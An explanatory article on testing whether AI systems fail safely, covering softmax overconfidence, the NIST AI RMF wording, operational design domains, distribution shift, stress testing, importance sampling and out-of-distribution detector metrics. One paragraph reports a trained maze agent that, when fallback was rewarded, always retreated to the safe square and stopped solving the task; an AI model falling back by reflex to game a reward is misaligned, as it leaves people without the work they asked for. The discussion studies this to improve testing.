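# Testing Whether AI Systems Fail Safely, and When to Test Them Again

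## What it means for an AI system to fail safely

An AI system fails safely if it ends up in a state that does little or no harm when it cannot handle a situation. It may decline to answer, stop moving, hand the job to a person or switch to something simpler. Engineers worked on this problem long before AI, and the usual example is railway signalling. In the classic design, a signal can show green only while an electric current holds a relay (a switch worked by a magnet) closed. If the cable breaks, the current stops, the relay opens and the signal turns red, even if nobody has noticed the break.

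The equipment that detects trains works on the same principle. *Track circuits explained* (2019), a guide from Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's rail infrastructure, describes a current that passes from one rail to the other through a relay. A train's wheels divert the current around the relay, and the signalling system treats the missing current as a train. A blown fuse, a broken rail or a stolen cable also cuts off the current, so the system normally treats a failed circuit as a train too. The signals stay red and trains are delayed, though staff can then signal some through by hand at reduced speed.

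An image classifier learns from labelled photographs to sort new ones into a fixed set of classes. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a user who shows an apple to a bird species classifier. The system could answer that it found no bird, if its developers had provided for that. An ordinary classifier names a bird, possibly with very high confidence, even though the program is running as written.

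### Why there is usually no error signal

Conventional software often fails visibly. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, gives the examples of a program crashing, a sensor disconnecting and a controller returning an error. A learned system, by contrast, is in effect a long formula whose numbers come from training, and it produces an output for any image of the right size. Unless someone adds a check, the system doesn't compare the image with the kinds of image it was trained on.

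The last step in most classifiers hides the problem further. The network gives each class a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Say a classifier knows three birds, and a photograph of a robin scores 8 for robin, 2 for wren and 1 for crow. The robin's share, which is the classifier's confidence in that answer, is 2,981 / (2,981 + 7.4 + 2.7), or 99.7%. Now say a photograph of an apple, which resembles every bird less, scores 3, −3 and −4, five points lower on each. The robin's share is 20.09 / (20.09 + 0.05 + 0.02), again 99.7%, because softmax depends only on the gaps between scores.

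This relies on what researchers call the closed-set assumption, that every input belongs to one of the known classes. Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025), in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, describe modern visual recognition systems as highly sensitive to violations of it.

High confidence is also normal, so it carries little information. *ADS-C* (2026) measured this on standard image collections. For the median image in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the classifier gave about 0.6% of the probability to all classes other than its top choice combined. For Tiny-ImageNet, which has twice as many classes, the figure was 0.04%. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) give a geometric reason why high confidence can hide errors. One vision model they studied describes each image by 768 numbers and computes a single confidence from them. Around any given image, small changes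 in 767 of the 768 possible directions leave that confidence practically unchanged. This worries them because deployed vision systems accept confident predictions automatically, so nobody checks the confident errors.

The problem extends beyond photographs of birds. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) lists a chest X-ray model that confidently misses a small nodule, and a code scanner that labels a program "safe" when it contains a well-known type of security hole. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, which can reach a wrong answer with no detectable anomaly along the way.

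A downstream safety monitor may not help either if it relies on the same mistaken output. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) tested a driving system whose classifier misread traffic signs. The safety assessment still reported a fully safe state when the vehicle was above the true speed limit.

### Failing, and failing safely

A system fails when it doesn't do what it should, such as when it gives a wrong label, misses an obstacle, or gives no answer when the user needs one. Harm is injury to people, or damage to their property, interests or surroundings. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. Calling an apple a robin is a failure that creates almost no hazard. The missed nodule does create a hazard, which leads to harm if no doctor finds the nodule in time.

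The safe state is the condition a system should end in after a failure, chosen because it does little or no harm. Hermann Kopetz, a specialist in real-time computing, treats it as a state of the thing being controlled rather than of the computer. For example, a computer that shuts down in an orderly way while steering a car on a motorway has not reached a safe state.

A fallback is whatever takes the system to the safe state, whether that is a refusal, a stop, a simpler controller or a person. Designers can arrange several fallbacks in sequence. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), a robot that finds no permissible action first tries to brake to a stop. If that fails, it reverses to the last position where it had a permissible action, then searches again for a plan, and finally calls for a human operator.

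Abstention means declining to give an answer or take an action. It is the simplest fallback for a classifier. The usual rule, which Shin and Kim also use, is to output the prediction if the confidence reaches a threshold and to abstain otherwise.

A system that fails more often can still be the safer one. Suppose classifiers A and B receive the same 1,000 photographs. A always answers, and gets 950 right and 50 wrong. B gets 900 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on the other 90. B has failed 100 times, twice as often as A, but in 90 of those cases someone knows that the photograph still needs a label. B's coverage (the share of inputs on which it answers) is 91%, and about 1.1% of its answers are wrong, compared with 5% of A's. A is probably the better product for sorting holiday pictures, but B seems clearly better for X-rays if a radiologist is free to read the 90 it doesn't label.

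A system can fall back too often. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses a maze in which an agent can reach the goal (success), walk to an easier safe square (fallback), or hit a wall or run out of time (error). The researchers trained the agent with two standard methods of reinforcement learning, which adjust behaviour to earn more reward. When the safe square earned a reward of 0.4, the agent soon went there every time and stopped solving the maze. When it earned 0.1, the agent's use of the safe square fell towards zero under one of the methods. The researchers' own method produced more successes and fewer errors than either, so the trade-off between successes and errors is not fixed. A test that counts only errors would give a perfect score to an agent that always goes to the safe square. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* therefore treats the frequency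 of fallbacks as a figure to report alongside the collision rate.

### Fail-silent, fail-operational and graceful degradation

Engineers have names for different ways of failing, and they do not use them consistently. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, collected definitions from the car industry and neighbouring fields and found that they overlap and sometimes contradict each other. These are the senses that matter for AI systems:

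- A fail-silent component goes quiet: once it has failed, it gives no output at all. An example is a distance sensor that stops transmitting when its self-test fails. This is safe only if the rest of the vehicle can do without the sensor.
- A fail-operational system keeps up at least a reduced service. If a driverless car's main computer dies, a backup computer steers it slowly to the hard shoulder.
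- Graceful degradation means that performance falls off gradually as conditions get worse. As fog thickens and its camera range shrinks, a delivery robot slows down in step.

Some authors in Stolte and colleagues' survey would object to the middle definition. They reserve "fail-operational" for systems that lose no performance, and call a reduced service "fail-degraded". Kopetz requires only a minimal level of service for a system to be "fail-operational". Two other authors use "fail-safe" for a system that does not fail at all. So the label on a product means little until the maker states which service survives, after which faults, and for how long. These details matter a lot in a driverless car because no person is there to take over.

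The survey also cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's condition that a component is fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure in a stated situation. This limit applies even to railway signalling. Network Rail notes that crushed leaves or ice can insulate the rails and make a track circuit unreliable. The signalling was designed to protect against a missing connection, but at Clapham Junction in London in 1988, a stray wire added a connection and produced a false green signal. The resulting collision killed 35 people.

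### The NIST wording

The best-known official statement of what to check is in NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, released on 26 January 2023. Its central part, the *AI RMF Core* (2023), lists outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under Measure 2.6, the safety outcome, the organisation evaluates the system "regularly for safety risks". Before deployment, the organisation should also demonstrate that the system is safe, that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance", and that "it can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits".

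The word "regularly" in Measure 2.6 suggests re-evaluation, which means repeating safety tests on a system already assessed, either on a schedule or after a change. NIST calls for testing both before deployment and during operation, but the measure doesn't specify how often. A firm that updates its model monthly and tests it once a year could therefore claim to comply.

Measure 2.6 does not specify to whom a system's safety must be demonstrated or what standard of proof applies. A company could use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It could also seek certification, which is a formal statement, usually by an independent body, that a system met stated requirements when the body assessed it. Measure 2.6 requires neither. A neighbouring outcome calls for assessors who are independent or who at least did not work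 on the system as front-line developers, so a company can demonstrate safety entirely in-house.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. Risk tolerance is the level of risk an organisation or regulator has said in advance it will accept. Under Map 1.5, the organisation determines and documents its own tolerance, and the Core does not include a figure. So two companies could run the same system, get the same test results and reach opposite verdicts while both following the framework.

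Under Measure 2.6, a system should fail safely, "particularly" beyond its knowledge limits. These limits are the boundary of the inputs, tasks and conditions for which there is evidence that the system works. The word "particularly" matters because systems also fail on familiar inputs and should do so safely there too. Under Map 2.2, the organisation documents the limits, but Map 2.2 gives no method for finding them. Phillips and colleagues add that a system should run only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when its confidence in the output is sufficient. Both conditions are necessary, because a system can be confident about an input it was not designed for. In the softmax example, the apple was classified as a bird with enough confidence to meet any reasonable threshold. Measure 2.6 does not specify what a safe failure would look like for a given system. It lists reliability,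 robustness, real-time monitoring and response times as things to measure, but it sets no thresholds for them.

The wording of Measure 2.6 is still useful because it brings the right claims together, and a framework for every sector could hardly set one failure rate for both bird apps and surgical robots. But an organisation cannot pass or fail the measure until it has specified for itself what the wording leaves open.

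NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary. NIST says on its website that it is revising the framework but has not posted a new draft there, so the 2023 text still stands. The framework now opens with a notice about the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change. Measure 2.6 contains no such references. In April 2026, NIST also released a concept note for a version aimed at critical infrastructure.

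Readers looking for the framework may encounter a change in terminology. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports a September order directing US agencies to replace "AI" with "superintelligence". NIST's topic page for the field, *Super intelligence* (2017), uses the new name but lists the framework under the old one.

### The order of the work

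Checking whether a system fails safely takes seven steps. Each step except setting the tolerance needs the results of earlier ones. An organisation should write the tolerance down before any results come in, or it will be tempted to choose a figure that the system happens to meet.

1. State the system's knowledge limits and its safe state.
2. Build tests that go beyond those limits.
3. Measure how often the system detects that it is past them. For a classifier this is out-of-distribution detection, the spotting of inputs unlike its training and test data.
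4. Trigger the fallback and check that it reaches the safe state.
5. Estimate the residual risk from the results.
6. Compare the estimate with the risk tolerance.
7. Repeat the tests on a schedule, and whenever the system, its inputs or its use has changed enough to put the old results in doubt.

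## Stating the limits and the safe state, and building tests beyond them

In an invented example, an AI system grades 100,000 photographs of the back of the eye each year for diabetic eye disease, which can cause blindness if untreated. About 2% of the photographs, or 2,000 a year, lie beyond the system's knowledge limits. Its safe state for these is referral to a human reader, who grades them instead. A real screening programme would also have to write down what puts a photograph beyond the limits before anyone could test what happens to it.

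### Writing down the limits

Makers of driverless cars start from an operational design domain, the written list of conditions in which a system is meant to operate. For a car it covers things like road types, weather and time of day. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending the idea to AI systems in general. For the eye system, the list might read:

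- Patients: adults with diabetes, from the six clinics that supplied the test photographs.
- Equipment: two named camera models, with the patient's pupils dilated.
- Picture: the centre of the retina fully in view, with sharpness and brightness above stated minimums.
- Task: grading diabetic eye disease, and no other condition.

Each line needs supporting evidence. If the developers tested only one of the two cameras, the other is beyond the knowledge limits, however similar it is.

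A good entry also specifies what the system must do when the condition fails. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) describes a model that estimates a helicopter's weight from 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power. The component must output "validity=True" when the inputs lie inside the domain and "validity=False" otherwise, which a tester can check directly.

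Limits are harder to set for photographs than for flight parameters. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that engineers often use machine learning because nobody can fully specify the domain. They can still set limits on the whole system, such as an aircraft's position and speed, but nobody can write down a permitted range for every pixel. The eye system can read the camera model from the image file and measure the picture's sharpness, but it has no similar check for a disease it was never trained on. For that it relies on a detector, which scores how unfamiliar or uncertain an input is and triggers the fallback when the score passes a threshold.

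For an agent, which takes actions as well as giving answers, the limits also cover what it is permitted to do. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that is physically able to navigate a crowded hospital corridor but is barred by hospital policy at certain hours. *Agentic Problem Frames* (Park, 2026) suggests writing an "Agentic Job Description" that states what an agent has authority over, the context it works in and how to judge its results. Park tried this on a travel-booking agent and a supervisor for industrial equipment, and presents the two cases only as conceptual proof.

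### Inside the domain and beyond the model

A written domain describes what the designers intended, and the model may not have learned all of it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, shows the difference with a map of nested regions. The outermost region is everything the system could encounter. It contains the operational design domain, which in turn contains the part of the domain that the model has learned. The learned part has holes where the model still goes wrong.

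Their example is a traffic-sign detector built for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but it appears in so few training images that the model may never learn it. Another European sign may fall in one of the holes because the developers chose the settings with the best overall score on the training data, and the model failed to learn that sign under those settings.

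An input can meet every condition in the written domain and still be unlike most of the model's training data. In the eye clinic, it could be a photograph from an 85-year-old woman whose cataract clouds the picture. She meets the conditions because she is an adult with diabetes at a listed clinic, but the training set may have contained only nine photographs like hers.

A test made up entirely of Chinese signs would not measure how well a model reads the rare European one. An average score can also hide failures on that sign. If only 20 of the 10,000 signs in a test set are the rare one, a model that misreads all 20 loses just 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. The tester therefore has to score each kind of sign separately, with enough examples of each. Hodge and colleagues report that when engineers find a weakly covered area, they currently refine the requirements or shrink the domain.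 Collecting more data is another option. Shrinking the domain is not possible for a car that is supposed to drive anywhere.

### When conditions change

Covariate shift is a change in how often different inputs occur, while the correct answer for any given input stays the same. For an input x with correct label y, p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then deployed at night. Other causes include rain or fog heavier than the designers anticipated, a degraded camera mounting, and importing a car built for US roads to the UK. For the eye system, switching to a camera with a yellower tint would cause a covariate shift.

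The relation between input and label can also change, which Hodge and colleagues call concept shift. Suppose the health service revises its grading rules, so that an eye previously graded "mild" now needs treatment. The photographs look the same as before, so a detector that examines only photographs cannot detect the change. The system will keep grading by the old rules with full confidence. Tests for this kind of change have to start from the labels, by having specialists regrade old photographs under the new rules.

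Whether a shift in the inputs does damage depends partly on whether the model predicts effects from causes or causes from effects. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model that predicts an effect from its cause is learning something like a physical law, so the relation should still hold when the inputs shift. An object recognition model does the reverse, inferring the object from the image it causes. A change in how common each object is therefore also changes how likely a given image is to show that object.

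The eye system has this problem, because the disease causes the spots in the photograph. Suppose a pattern of spots appears in 90% of diseased eyes and 10% of healthy ones. At a clinic where 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, 90 diseased and 90 healthy patients show the pattern, so half the patients with the pattern have the disease. At a clinic with the same camera and the same disease, but where 20 of every 1,000 patients have it, 18 diseased and 98 healthy patients show the pattern, so only 16% of those with the pattern have the disease. A test at new sites should therefore include clinics with different disease rates as well as different equipment.

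### Choosing the safe state

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends designing for graceful degradation in high-stakes uses, because an agent that abstains or asks for clarification is better than one that is confidently wrong. That is usually right, but abstaining can also do harm.

| System | Candidate safe state | Harm that state can itself cause |
|---|---|---|
| Medical image reader | A human reader grades the image | Treatment comes too late if the queue is long |
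| Chatbot | It declines and points to a person or service | A user in an emergency loses time or turns to a worse source |
| Software agent | It pauses before an irreversible step and asks, or undoes its changes | A half-finished job leaves records inconsistent, or the undo wipes out someone else's work |
| Robotaxi | It stops out of the way of traffic | The car blocks an ambulance or strands a passenger beside a fast road |

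Choosing a safe state means imagining the system entering each candidate at the worst possible moment, then asking who has to be available and how long the state can last before it becomes dangerous itself. The answers may differ within one system, so a robotaxi could need one safe state for a quiet street and another for a tunnel.

The eye system's 2,000 referrals a year come to eight per working day, assuming 250 working days a year. One human reader can probably manage that. But if a camera fault makes every photograph unreadable, the readers will receive a full day's 400 photographs at once. The designers need to state how many referrals the readers can handle and what happens above that number. They should also say when a referral counts as complete. Flagging a photograph in a database doesn't protect the patient by itself, so the safe state might be "a human reader has graded the photograph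 within two weeks".

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) holds that a software agent should not be able to delete files permanently, move money or send critical emails unless a person has authorised the step or there is a proven way to reverse it. Unless such a rule is already in place when something goes wrong, the agent may have no safe state left to return to by the time anyone notices.

### Where test cases come from

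The most realistic tests use natural shifts in the data, such as photographs from a clinic, season or camera model that the developers kept out of training. A change of task can also shift the data, even in the same building. Hodge and colleagues give the examples of a hospital cleaning robot, which encounters different data from a delivery robot in the same hospital, and a robot that switches from dealing with staff to dealing with patients. In real data, unusual conditions occur together as they do in life, but the data contains only what has already happened.

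Graded corruptions let a tester choose the difficulty. For example, she can take a photograph that the system grades correctly, blur it in five steps, and record when the grade becomes wrong and when the system refers the photograph. If the grade goes wrong at step three and referrals start at step five, the system fails unsafely at steps three and four. However, artificial blur only approximates the effect of a dirty lens. Generative models can produce more varied pictures near the edge of the domain, but Hodge and colleagues warn that such pictures derive from the existing data and can reinforce its biases.

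To test an unknown category, developers can remove one disease from the training data, retrain the system and then show it that disease. They can avoid retraining by collecting examples of a disease that was never in the training set, provided somebody can confirm that it wasn't.

Some inputs are familiar, but the system cannot properly answer them. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tests this with chatbots that have a stated purpose, scoring both whether they refuse questions outside that purpose and whether they still answer questions within it. For the eye system, an equivalent case is a sharp photograph in which an eyelid hides the part needed to grade it.

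Testers can also make signals missing or faulty by unplugging a sensor, freezing its last reading or changing its units. Hodge and colleagues describe a software module that assumes Celsius while the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. Agents depend on outside tools much as other systems depend on sensors, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* lists network timeouts, changed data formats and abnormal return values as things an agent should handle without a chain of failures. At the eye clinic, a faulty input might be a file that cuts off halfway or a left eye labelled as a right one.

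Finally, conditions that are harmless one at a time can cause a failure together. Dividing each of the helicopter's 14 parameters into low, medium and high gives 3^14, or 4,782,969, combinations, which would take about nine years to test at one minute each. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) accepts that nobody can list every situation and calls instead for tests that cover all the essential scenarios in the original design. A common compromise is to cover every pair of settings. The 14 parameters form 91 pairs, each with nine combinations of settings, for a total of 819. Each flight tests 91 of these, and a few dozen well-chosen flights can cover them all, though they may miss a failure that needs three conditions at the same time.

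### Near cases, far cases and harmful cases

A far case, such as a photograph of a shoe sent to the eye system, is obviously different from anything in the training data. A near case, such as an eye with a rare tumour that looks like ordinary diabetic damage, closely resembles the training data but means something else. Near cases are harder to detect because the algorithm has often learned to compare textures or shapes, which may look similar even when the meaning differs. Hodge and colleagues describe the gap in performance between near and far cases as an open problem.

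Strangeness is a poor guide to harm, so tests should not simply contain the strangest inputs available. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat "unfamiliar" as if it meant "unsafe", and repeat an example from McAllister and colleagues in which a robot learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. In a building with black ceilings, its detector for unfamiliar inputs may well raise an alarm, although ceiling colour has nothing to do with avoiding collisions.

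Testers should therefore weight cases by how much harm would result if the system got them wrong. Suppose the eye clinic receives 300 photographs a year that don't show the eye at all, and 20 that show an unfamiliar tumour. If the system misses one of the 300, the patient has to come back, which the clinic scores as 1 unit of harm. Missing a tumour could blind or kill the patient, so the clinic scores it as 500. If the system missed all of them, the photographs without an eye would cause 300 units of harm and the tumours 10,000. The scores are debatable, but the ratio between them would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 30 to reverse the order.

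*An Adaptive Testing Approach Based on Field Data* (2025) provides some experimental support for this. It tested a network of body sensors that raises an alarm when a patient's condition worsens, and compared three ways of adjusting the test inputs during testing with a version that did not adjust them. All three did better, and the largest improvement came from concentrating on moments when the simulated patient was critically ill.

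### Searching for rare failures

Hand-built test cases find the failures that someone thought of. For systems that act over time, such as ships and cars, testers can also run a simulator and have an algorithm search for failures. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* distinguishes three goals for this search: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure.

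Finding any failure is often too easy to be useful. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that an oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment, and no driver could avoid the crash. Their method therefore looks for the most likely path to a failure. At each step of a simulation, an algorithm picks a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a turn by another aircraft. It learns by trial and error from a score with three parts:

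1. If the run ends in a failure, the algorithm receives a reward.
2. If the run ends without one, it receives a penalty equal to the miss distance, so a near miss scores better than a wide one.
3. At every step before the end, it receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it picked. This is a small penalty for a common disturbance and a large one for a rare disturbance.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so likelier paths score higher. Three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each have a joint probability of 0.001 and a score of −6.9. One disturbance with a probability of 0.0001 and two with a probability of 0.5 have a joint probability of 0.000025 and a score of −10.6. If both paths end in a collision, the algorithm ranks the first higher because it is 40 times as likely. Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes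 of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and reported the near-collisions they found to its developers. A variant searches for situations in which a new version of a system fails and the old one does not, which is useful after an update.

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of this to ships. An algorithm steered two other vessels to try to cause a collision with a ship that had automatic collision avoidance, and it succeeded in 68 of 100 traffic situations. Because the algorithm was steering the vessels to cause collisions, this figure is not a collision rate at sea.

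Earlier versions of the method let the algorithm control the other ship's movements directly, which produced some unrealistic failures, such as ships that continuously chased their target. Sitorus and colleagues let each vessel choose at most five waypoints, capped the turning angle at 30 degrees and penalised abrupt changes of course. The paths look smoother as a result, but the researchers chose smoothness as a stand-in for likelihood rather than deriving it from records of how real crews steer. The search also needs a lot of computation, with each training run taking around five days on 64 processor cores.

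A search that finds no failures is only weak evidence that a system is safe. In two of the traffic situations that Sitorus and colleagues discuss, no collision was possible because the other vessels were too far away, too slow or on the wrong paths to reach the ship. In another, their main algorithm found no collision, but a different algorithm found one that involved a wide approach followed by a sharp turn. If they had run only the main algorithm, they might have counted that situation as safe.

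The simulator itself can also cause a failure. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) therefore runs the same scenario in three simulators and counts a failure as a real defect in the driving system only if it occurs in all three.

Importance sampling serves the third goal, estimating how probable a failure is. The tester deliberately runs too many dangerous cases and then corrects for having done so. Each result gets a weight:

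weight = (how often the condition occurs in normal use) / (how often it occurs in the test)

Suppose 1% of normal driving falls in a danger zone where the car ahead is close and fast. In 1,000 ordinary tests, only about ten would land there. Now suppose we draw half the tests from the danger zone and half from normal driving. About 505 of the 1,000 tests land in the zone, 500 on purpose and five by chance. Each of these gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.505, or 0.0198. If 404 of them end in a crash, the estimated failure rate is 404 × 0.0198 / 1,000, or 0.8%. This matches the direct calculation, 80% of 1%, but it is based on 404 observed crashes, whereas ordinary testing would have produced about eight.

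The tester draws half the cases from normal driving in case she has put the danger zone in the wrong place. Each test outside the zone has a weight of 0.99 / 0.495 = 2, so a single crash there adds 0.2 percentage points to the estimate. If she drew every case from the zone, she would miss any crash outside it.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses this mixture to calculate an upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the test results at a stated confidence level. In a simulation of one car braking behind another, the true failure rate was about 0.845%, and the failures lay in a thin strip at the edge of the conditions that a simpler model had marked as safe. Running 100 times as many tests shrank the gap between the bound and the true rate by a factor of roughly 100, compared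 with about ten for the ordinary method.

The gain was much smaller for a simulated drone that had to stay within a band of heights. After a million runs, their bound was 1.38% and the ordinary one 1.43%, with a true rate of about 1.37%. The danger zone they had mapped for the drone missed some failures, and an inaccurate map reduces the benefit.

DNV, an assurance company with a researcher on the paper, sets out two conditions in its article about the same work, *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. The simulator has to match the real system well enough, and the assumptions about normal operation have to be right. The second condition matters most for unfamiliar inputs. A tester can weight hard braking by estimating how often it occurs, but she has no way to do this for an obstacle that nobody has thought to put in the simulator.

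### How a test set misleads

A detector can do well on a test because its developers tuned it on the same kind of case. If they set its threshold using blurred photographs and then test it on other blurred photographs, they learn little about how it would handle tumours. Hodge and colleagues note that models may perform well on the kinds of unfamiliar data used in development and poorly on new kinds. The remedy is to hold back whole kinds of case, not just individual pictures. It also helps if the testers are independent of the developers, as Hodge and colleagues require for checks on a model before deployment. Large pretrained models are harder to test this way because their training data is vast and varied and may already include the supposedly unknown cases.

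The mix of near and far cases in a test set can also make a catch rate misleading. Say a detector catches 99% of far cases and 60% of near ones. On a test set with 900 far cases and 100 near ones, it catches 891 + 60 = 951 out of 1,000, or 95%. If real use has the reverse mix, it catches 99 + 540 = 639, or 64%. Reporting separate catch rates for near and far cases avoids the problem. Hodge and colleagues say that the performance of these algorithms depends heavily on which unfamiliar samples the evaluators choose, so a single catch rate without a description of the test set is almost meaningless.

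The most fundamental objection is that no list of unknowns can be complete. Hodge and colleagues agree that nobody can fully specify an open environment at design time or test it exhaustively. A tester who has tried tumours, blur and shoes has still not tried any new kinds of input that appear next year.

The best available approach is to describe the known inputs instead of the unknown ones. A detector can learn a boundary around the photographs for which there is good evidence and refer everything outside it, so nobody has to foresee each unknown. Testers then have a narrower claim to check, which is that inputs outside the boundary trigger the fallback. They can challenge it with kinds of cases that were not used to draw the boundary. With ten kinds, they could tune the detector on nine and test it on the tenth, repeat this until each kind has been held out once, and report the worst result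 as well as the average.

This reply is good but incomplete, because somebody thought of the ten kinds, and the next surprise may be nothing like them. Near cases can fall inside the boundary because they resemble the known photographs. The boundary can also exclude harmless novelty such as the black ceiling. Hodge and colleagues concede that confining a system to its stated domain limits its usefulness. That limit seems acceptable for the eye system, since a needless referral takes a few minutes of a reader's time. But a robotaxi that stopped for every unfamiliar object would create new hazards.

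The clinic can also look for kinds of photograph that nobody anticipated by having human readers regrade a random 500 of the year's photographs, including ones the system accepted. The readers can expect about ten to fall outside the system's limits, and some of those may be of a kind that no test included.

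## Measuring whether a classifier notices unfamiliar input

Once the test cases exist, a tester can run them and count how many the system refers. That number depends on how the detector scores each input. Many published detectors take the score from an already trained classifier, so a developer can add one without retraining.

### How detectors score an input

The standard baseline is the highest class probability, the same confidence figure as in the softmax example:

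score(x) = the largest of p(1|x), p(2|x), ..., p(K|x)

Here x is the input and p(1|x) is the probability the classifier assigns to the first of its K classes. A low score triggers the fallback. The apple scored 99.7%, the same as the robin, so this detector would not trigger the fallback.

The energy score uses the raw class scores, z1 to zK, from before softmax discards their overall level:

score(x) = ln(e^z1 + e^z2 + ... + e^zK)

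The robin gets ln(2,981 + 7.4 + 2.7) = 8.0 and the apple gets ln(20.09 + 0.05 + 0.02) = 3.0, so a threshold of 5 would separate them. But ordinary training doesn't force unfamiliar images to have low raw scores, and many don't.

Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the training data. Just before its last step, a network describes each image by a list of numbers called features. One method takes the distance from the new image's features to those of its k-th nearest training image. Another, the Mahalanobis distance, starts from the centre of the nearest class and allows for how much each feature normally varies:

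score(x) = −(the smallest value, over all classes c, of (f − μc) Σ⁻¹ (f − μc)ᵀ)

In this formula, f is the feature list of the new image, μc is the average feature list of class c, and Σ is a table of how the features vary, separately and together. If there are only two features and they vary independently, the formula squares each feature's difference from the average, divides it by that feature's variance and adds the results. Suppose the variances are 1 and 0.04. An image that differs from the average by two units in only the first feature gets 4 / 1 = 4, while an image that differs by one unit in only the second gets 1 / 0.04 = 25. The second image counts as more unfamiliar, even though it is closer to the average, because training images vary much less in the second feature.

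A developer can also train several models on the same data and measure how much they disagree:

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that runs from 0 bits (certain) to 1 bit (50–50) when there are two classes. Suppose one model gives a 99% probability that an eye is healthy and another gives a 99% probability that it is diseased. Their average prediction is 50–50, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each model's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. The disagreement is the difference, 0.92 bits. If both models had predicted 50–50, the disagreement would be zero, because both predictions would indicate that the picture is ambiguous.

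Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels instead of a single label, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. To get a 90% guarantee for the eye system, the developer could set aside 99 labelled photographs, calculate 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct grade for each, and take the 90th smallest result. (With n photographs and a permitted miss rate of α, she takes the result ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.) If that result is 0.8, the set for a new photograph contains every grade with a probability of at least 0.2. For example, if the classifier gives a photograph 55% for "mild", 30% for "moderate" and 15% for "none", the set is {mild, moderate}. The clinic could refer any photograph whose set doesn't contain exactly one grade.

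The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new photograph and the 99 old ones were equally likely to arrive in any order. A photograph from a new camera breaks this assumption. The guarantee also holds only on average. If 2% of the photographs were unfamiliar, both among the 99 and in use, the sets could be right for 92% of the familiar photographs and none of the unfamiliar ones, and still reach 90% overall.

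### AUROC and false alarms

The usual summary of a detector's performance is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. If two familiar inputs score 0.9 and 0.6 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.3, three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75.

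A second common measure sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs, then reports the share of familiar inputs that it flags by mistake. Papers often label this "FPR@95", but *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same label for the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. Anyone comparing two papers has to check which rate each one fixed at 95%.

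AUROC can mislead because it averages over every threshold, including many that nobody would use. Suppose a detector flags inputs with low scores, and nine in ten unfamiliar inputs score below every familiar input while the tenth scores above them all. The AUROC is 0.90, a high score, but the detector cannot catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs without flagging every familiar one. A different detector, whose scores form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, could have the same AUROC and flag only 43% of familiar inputs while catching 95% of unfamiliar ones.

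Neither measure depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are, but the share of alarms that are correct does. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of them with a false alarm rate of 5%. It flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so only about 16% of its 590 alarms are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall below 1%. At the eye clinic, where 2% of photographs are unfamiliar, the same detector would raise 1,900 correct alarms and 4,900 false ones a year. The human readers would receive 27 referrals per working day instead of the eight the clinic planned for.

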